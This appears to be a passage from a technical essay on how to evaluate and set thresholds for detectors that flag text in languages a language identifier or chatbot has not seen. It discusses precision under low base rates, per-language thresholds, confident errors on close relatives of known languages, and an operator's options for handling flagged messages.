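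Anyone who tested a detector on the original text would have measured how well it flags English. Even if just a fifth of the "unseen" texts are really English, a perfect detector appears to catch only 80% of them. A different speaker should therefore read a sample from each language, because native speakers can reliably check only their own, as Burchell warns in lecture slides on language identification.

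Very short texts are hard to classify even in known languages. Meister and colleagues found that UniLID was right 79.5% of the time on texts under 30 characters, 95.1% between 30 and 75, and 99.4% above 300. Van der Goot found that 100 characters are enough for robust identification, and Burchell advises being extremely suspicious of results on segments with fewer than five to seven tokens. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) points out that a very short text often doesn't contain enough information to single out one correct label. A chatbot's detector could wait for a second message or score the whole conversation.

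Messages that mix languages need their own test group, with known proportions, such as sentences that are 25%, 50% and 75% Basque. Known languages in an unusual written form also need their own group. Many people write Hindi in Latin letters, and a model trained only on Hindi in Devanagari may read this badly, but it would be wrong to tell them that the system doesn't know Hindi. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) reports that some web users write English words with Cherokee characters that look like Latin letters. A script check would correctly flag this text as unusual, but recording it as Cherokee would be a mistake.

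The most tempting mistake is to adjust the detector until it works on the test languages. It then says little about a language nobody thought of. The operator should divide the languages into separate sets:

1. The training languages supply ordinary text for setting the threshold, with separate text held back for measuring false alarms.
2. A few withheld languages serve for development, which includes choosing the score, the layer and any other settings.
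3. Other withheld languages, from different families, serve for one final test.

*DistDNA* follows the same principle. In each of five rounds, it treats 24 language models as known and six as unknown, and it keeps the unknown ones out of every step before the final test, including the choice of threshold. Withheld languages could be rotated in the same way, which would use scarce data well but require retraining the small model in each round.

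### Base rates and false alarms

A detector can do well on a balanced test and still raise mostly false alarms in use, because texts in unseen languages are usually rare. Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 texts, of which 10,000 are in unseen languages. If the detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 9,500 correct flags and 49,500 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 16%.

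Caswell and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f),

where x is the share of texts in the class of interest, r is the share of those texts that the system catches and f is its false positive rate. The table applies it to several detectors.

| Share of texts in unseen languages | Caught | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
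| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |

Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves only 990 false flags and raises precision to about 91%. But a stricter threshold usually catches fewer unseen texts, as in the third row. FPR95 doesn't show how many unseen texts the detector would still catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the operator should report that number directly.

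Measuring a rate as low as 0.1% takes a lot of text. Even if the detector flags none of 3,000 ordinary texts, the operator can only be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Measuring missed texts in live traffic is harder. In the first row, 500 unseen texts get through among 941,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 1,900 unflagged texts, on average, to find one. Speakers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flags, but estimating the share caught requires the test set.

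A language identifier's precision in use can be far lower than its benchmark score suggests. In 2020 Caswell and colleagues trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages and measured a median F1 of about 98% on held-out text. They also ran similar identifiers on a web crawl and, for seventeen languages, had people who spoke the language or a closely related one check samples. The median precision across those languages was about 5%.

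Rarity alone can cause a gap that large. In the paper's example, 10,000 of 100 billion web pages are in the target language, and the identifier finds 99% of them with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It collects 9,900 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones, so less than 0.1% of the collected pages are in the target language. The identifier also made errors on web text that the clean test text did not reveal. Half of the "Oromo" data was English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because pieces of that word are common in Oromo. Most of the "Uyghur" data was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, which the identifier had been trained on only in Cyrillic. A larger neural identifier, trained partly on the crawled text, raised median precision to 71%.

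Language identifiers can still mislabel most of the documents they assign to a language. For *FineWeb2*, which used GlotLID, native speakers checked 2,000 documents labelled as each of three languages. Precision was 69% for Bavarian, but 2.1% for Gilaki, a language of Iran, and 1.75% for Moroccan Arabic. Keeping mainly documents that contained words distinctive of the language raised precision to 95%, 27% and 4%. Gilaki was among the worst cases by the team's measure of contamination, so these figures don't describe small languages in general.

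A second check on flagged texts can raise precision without making the first detector stricter. Suppose a slower method, such as a comparison with Goldfish models, confirms 90% of the correct flags and only 2% of the false ones. The 59,000 flags would fall to 9,540, of which 8,550 are correct, a precision of about 90%. This works only if the two methods make different mistakes, which they would not if, for example, spelling errors affected both scores.

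### One threshold or one per language

The simplest way to set a threshold is to choose an acceptable false positive rate α, score many ordinary texts, and use the 1 − α quantile of their scores, so that only a share α of them exceed it. This method needs no examples of unseen languages. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), which studies the detection of hidden statistical marks in machine-written text, compares a global threshold, set on ordinary text from all languages together, with per-language thresholds, each set on ordinary text from one language.

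A global threshold can treat speakers of different languages very unequally. Suppose that 980,000 of the ordinary messages are in English and 10,000 are in Swahili, both training languages. A threshold that flags 0.6% of the English messages and 40% of the Swahili ones has an overall false positive rate of about 1%. Swahili speakers send about 1% of the ordinary messages but receive about 40% of the false flags. The overall rate also depends on the mix of languages. If half of the ordinary messages were in Swahili and the rest in English, the same threshold would flag about 20% of all ordinary messages.

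A related task shows the same trade-off. UniLID may replace a label if the top-scoring language leads the runner-up by less than a threshold. In one experiment, Meister and colleagues replaced the per-language thresholds with a shared one and also relaxed the rule for choosing a replacement label. The average F1 rose from 0.949 to 0.953, but nine languages each lost more than 0.10. The researchers kept the per-language thresholds.

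*FineWeb2* also sets thresholds by language, to decide which web documents to keep. Some older corpora used a single cutoff on the identifier's confidence, 0.7 for mC4 and 0.5 for CC-100. FineWeb2's cutoff for each language is

max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation)),

computed from the confidence scores of all documents with that label. If the median is 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.10, the cutoff is 0.75. The outer limits keep it between 0.3 and 0.9. The difference from a global rule can be large. With GlotLID's scores, a cutoff of 0.7 would discard 3% of the documents labelled Arabic but more than 70% of those labelled Swahili.

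The team derived the rule from experiments in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each language, they filtered the data at several cutoffs, trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters on each version and compared the models on benchmark tasks. The formula's cutoff matched the best range in seven languages, but was too low for Chinese and too high for Hindi. Some differences were tiny. In Thai, the formula's cutoff gave the same score as no cutoff, 6.8%. In Swahili, it raised the score from 8.8% to 10.9%.

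They then tested the finished corpus on five languages that they had not used to design it: German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese. It beat earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages tested in total. Testing on new languages is a sound way to check for overfitting, but it tests the whole process and not the cutoff alone. All five languages also have plenty of text, so the result provides little evidence of how the rule works for the hundreds of small languages in the corpus.

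An operator should adapt the threshold to each language but not use the same formula. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% lie more than one standard deviation below the median. Flagging 16% of a language's ordinary messages would be harmful, even though discarding that much of a web corpus may not be. The quantile rule lets the operator choose the flagging rate directly.

Per-language thresholds also require enough data in each language. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026), a test of synthetic speech detectors in 66 languages, uses one threshold for all of them because separate ones would require labelled recordings in every target language. The requirement is easier to meet for out-of-distribution text, since the operator needs only ordinary text in the training languages. But 200 texts are too few to set a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, because one text is 0.5% of the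 sample. Meister and colleagues set no threshold for 26 languages that had fewer than 200 usable lines. For such languages, an operator could pool text from several languages in the same script.

A language identifier also has to select the threshold for each message. Text in an unseen language that is labelled Ligurian gets the Ligurian threshold, which may be too loose if the Ligurian reference texts are a mixture of languages, as in the earlier clustering example.

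### Confident mistakes on near unseen languages

Neither kind of threshold solves the problem of unseen languages that closely resemble known ones. Francoprovençal can be mistaken for Ligurian, and an identifier without a Galician label might assign a Galician message a 0.99 probability of being Portuguese. Raising the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 would not catch this message, but it would reject many ordinary messages in languages that have close relatives among the identifier's labels.

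*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) measured this kind of error on photographs. One classifier had labels for 100 bird species and received pictures of 100 others. It wrongly accepted 16% of those pictures overall, but 44% of the ones for which its confidence was at least 0.9. On aircraft, a stronger image model raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted from 48% to 87%. The weaker system accepted few pictures of any kind, which may explain part of the second increase.

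AUROC and FPR95 can hide these errors because they cover all the unknown texts, most of which may be easy to detect. An operator could adapt the measure that Chen and colleagues propose by taking the test texts in unseen languages that the identifier assigns to a training language with a confidence of at least 0.9, then calculating the share that the detector lets through. This share should appear next to the overall results, with a separate figure for each near language.

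Their remedy requires evidence from the predicted class itself. The system checks whether a picture lies close to that class's examples, whether it lies clearly closer to them than to another class's examples, and whether its neighbours belong to the class. Badly failing any one check is enough to count against the picture. For languages, the first check is similar to measuring how far a message lies from the predicted language's cluster.

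When Chen and colleagues set all the methods to reject the same share of known pictures, their method accepted the fewest high-confidence unknowns on all three datasets. But that share was 41% for birds and 70% for aircraft. At the bird rate, an operator with 990,000 ordinary messages would wrongly flag about 400,000 of them, which is too many to be practical. The rates for text may be quite different, but catching languages close to the known ones will probably always cause more false alarms than catching distant ones.

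An operator whose model passes a comprehension test in Galician may therefore prefer to let these messages through and check the language of the reply.

### What to do with a flagged text

In *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) recommend that an uncertain system ask for more data or pass the decision to a person. A chatbot operator has at least four options:

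- **Decline.** The system explains that it may not understand the language. This prevents invented answers, but a false flag denies someone a service that would have worked.
- **Ask.** The system asks which language the message is in, or offers to continue in another. The question has to be in a language that the sender is likely to read, so a short menu in several regional languages is safer than English alone.
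- **Route.** The system passes the message to a translation model or a specialised chatbot that covers the language. This only works if the identifier names the language correctly.
- **Send to a speaker.** A person can recognise what the software can't, but this takes time, costs money and requires the sender's consent to share the message.

The detector's precision limits which of these are practical. At one minute per message, reading the 59,000 flagged messages in the first example would take more than 980 hours. A false positive rate of 0.1% would reduce this to 10,490 messages and 175 hours.

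The right action also depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a flagged text really is in an unseen language. Acting on the flag makes sense when

p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (harm of a false flag).

If an invented answer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary question, and asking prevents that harm, the system should ask whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If wrongly declining does as much harm as an invented answer, the system should decline only when p is above 50%. A detector with a precision of 16% is therefore good enough for asking but not for declining. An invented answer to a medical or legal question does more harm, so the system should ask at a lower p. Wrongly declining such a question may also do more harm.

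False flags are likely to affect speakers of small languages most, even when those languages are in the training data. Their messages may use a dialect or spelling that is rare in the corpus, and there may be too little text to set a reliable threshold for their language. Someone who is repeatedly told that the system can't read their language may switch to English or Spanish. The operator would then see little demand for the language, so the service would be less likely to improve.

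As a safeguard, the system can let people correct it by naming their language and continuing anyway. The operator can count these corrections by language and have a speaker of each language check a sample of the messages. If most of the people who name Swahili are writing ordinary Swahili, the threshold for Swahili is too strict.
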